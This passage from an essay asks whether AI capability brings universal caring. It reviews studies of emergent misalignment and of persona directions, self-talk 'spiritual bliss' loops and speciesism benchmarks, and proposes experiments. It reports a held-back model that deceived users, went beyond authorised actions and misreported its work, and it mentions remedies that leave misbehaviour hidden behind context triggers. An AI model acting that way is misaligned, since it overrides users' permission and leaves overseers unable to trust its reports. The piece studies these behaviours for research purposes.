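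The assistant version of Llama may be gloomier because training a model to look out for harmful requests gives it a darker view of the world. Lopez-Sola and colleagues couldn't test this because they had only one pair of models. Still, both versions of Llama started from the same pre-training, so the assistant became gloomier after that stage. The eight assistants agreed on about half the positions in a broader survey, and some of that agreement may have the same source. They disagreed on collectivism, which only the two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, endorsed.

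### Narrow training with broad effects

People who hope that AIs will pick up human values sometimes argue that an AI that learns part of morality tends to learn the rest. There is some evidence that the parts are linked, but this also means that bad behaviour can spread. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

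*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after further training on risky financial data, Llama-3.3-70B gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time, up from zero. Its score on an honesty test also fell, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty. This more than restored its honesty score and also changed other components of its values, roughly halving the rate of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

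One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. Further training on reckless financial advice could teach the model a rule that applies only to finance, or it could strengthen a character that gives bad advice about everything. If strengthening the character is easier, the model also becomes worse in areas the new data didn't cover.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this explanation. As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers $h$, and particular directions in the space of such lists correspond to particular traits. The experimenters found a small set of directions $u_i$ linked to the bad character and subtracted them throughout the narrow training:

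$$h'=h-\sum_i (h\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

Here the $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The subtraction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned. The directions partly overlapped with the one for behaving as an assistant, but removing the overlap didn't change the result.

The links seem to exist before the narrow training starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how badly it would do on particular questions afterwards. This worked even with activity from the base model. Base models learn mostly from human text, so the links plausibly come from that text. In stories and news reports, people who do one kind of harm often do others. A mind that learned about the world in some other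 way might not connect insecure code with cruelty.

This offers some support for the view that components of human values can recur together, at least in AIs that learn from humans, but none for the idea that greater intelligence keeps those components kind. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, but severity correlated with model size at 0.67. A larger model may generalise better from whatever its trainers reward, including bad behaviour. Stopping training early usually prevented the problem while preserving over 90% of performance on the narrow task.

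The explanation remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes rival accounts, including one in which the model infers an intention from the data and another based on the training process. It also warns that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual scores don't distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability. Some remedies only hide the problem, so the model passes ordinary tests but still misbehaves when something in the context triggers it.

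### Conversations about unity and gratitude

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude talked freely to each other, they tended to drift into extravagant gratitude and abstract spiritual language. The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, because the conversations kept ending up there. This could be read as a mind discovering that all beings are one, as Pearce would expect.

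Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models. Each model had five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, starting with "Hello!" and with no assigned task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B settled into spiritual or symbolic language before the halfway point. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. So the effect also occurs in other companies' models, but it varies even among Anthropic's.

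*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes a similar pattern. When prompts kept GPT, Claude and Gemini models focused on their own processing, they all gave similar reports of having experiences, and newer and larger models did so more strongly. The models might have discovered something real about themselves. It might also be that models good at imitating human text produce such reports when they have only their own minds to discuss, because meditators and science fiction writers have written a great deal on that subject.

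Models can also talk about unity without giving weight to anyone's interests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues questioned the models after their conversations and found them more inclined to accept moral relativism, which fits poorly with the idea that they had discovered a moral truth. The models also became more likely to respond safely to dangerous requests, more so after conversations that reached spiritual bliss. But those conversations came mostly from different models than those that didn't, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer.

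### Concern for animals

How a model treats animals is a better test of universal caring, because animals can't reward it, punish it or complain about its answers. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) introduced *SpeciesismBench*, a set of test questions that measures whether models treat animals as mattering less because of their species. On a standard psychological scale, most models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than the average person. But in rescue dilemmas they favoured humans much more strongly than people do, and consistently chose to save one human rather than many animals.

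The models also treated some animals better than others. They almost always refused to continue harmful statements about cats, dogs or dolphins, but often accepted or elaborated on similar statements about pigs, cows and chickens. This difference is easy to predict from what people in rich countries write about their pets and the animals they eat, whereas nothing about intelligence explains it.

Even these attitudes depend on the setting. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task reordered models' preferences about animals more than their preferences about any other category of outcome. Most tests of concern for animals examine only what models write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) argues that researchers should also test what models do with tools, since a model that can explain what is wrong with bullfighting might still buy tickets to a bullfight.

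### A newer model that OpenAI held back

If greater capability reliably improved values, each new model would behave better than the last. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done.

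Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in some ways and was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

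This is a good counterexample to the claim that behaviour always improves with capability, but much weaker evidence that capability makes values worse. The press reports give no failure rates, and the new model's training may have differed from the old one's in many ways besides making it more capable. If OpenAI rewarded it for finishing difficult tasks, it may have learned to finish them whether or not it had permission. An agent that cared about everyone might also exceed its instructions if it thought that would help.

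### Separating intelligence from human text

To find out whether intelligence alone leads to caring, researchers would need to study capable agents that had learned nothing from humans. AlphaZero, the program that once made davidad doubt that intelligence brings moral understanding, learned by playing against itself, but chess has no other beings in it to care about. The agents would need a simulated world that contains other beings, including helpless ones.

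Suppose researchers train agents with different levels of capability to mine ore in such a world. The locals' movements show where the ore is, so the agents have to learn to predict those movements. Nothing an agent does during training can hurt or help a local, so training neither rewards nor discourages caring. A second group gets the same training and is also trained on human text. Neither group gets post-training to make it helpful.

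After training, the researchers offer each agent extra ore for killing $n$ locals, and raise the offer until it accepts. If it is indifferent at $m^*$ tonnes, the terminal weight it gives each local is about $w=m^*/n$. The researchers can then fit

$$w=\alpha+\beta C+\gamma T+\delta CT$$

where $C$ measures capability from zero upwards, and $T$ is 1 for agents that read human text and 0 for the rest.

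| If caring comes from | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | $w$ rises with capability even without text ($\beta>0$) |
| Human text, however capable the reader | Text raises $w$ by about the same amount at every level ($\gamma>0$) |
| Capable readers learning more from human text | $w$ rises with capability only in agents that read ($\delta>0$, $\beta\approx0$) |

We can't use present language models to distinguish the first row from the last, because all of them were trained on human text. The researchers could also train some agents alone and others among equals whose help they needed. If only the second group later spared the helpless locals, this would support Millidge's account of where affection comes from and show that affection can extend to beings with nothing to offer.

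A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a clever agent might work out that the simulated locals feel nothing and reasonably give them no weight. Pearce could answer that the agents feel nothing either, so his argument never applied to them, and a moral realist could say that the agents weren't intelligent enough. A positive result would be more informative, as long as the designers hadn't accidentally built their own sympathies into the world.

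A less ambitious experiment could use language models. Researchers could prepare two versions of the same training text, one unchanged and one edited so that people keep pigs as pets and eat dogs. They would remove arguments about animal ethics from both, then train base models of several sizes on each. If models absorb the values in their text, as Millidge thinks they do, those trained on the edited version should protect pigs and neglect dogs, and larger models should reflect the swap more closely. If thinking leads towards equal concern, the gap in concern between the two animals should shrink as models become more capable, whichever version they were trained on. The researchers could repeat the test after each stage of post-training to see how much of any remaining concern the developers had added.
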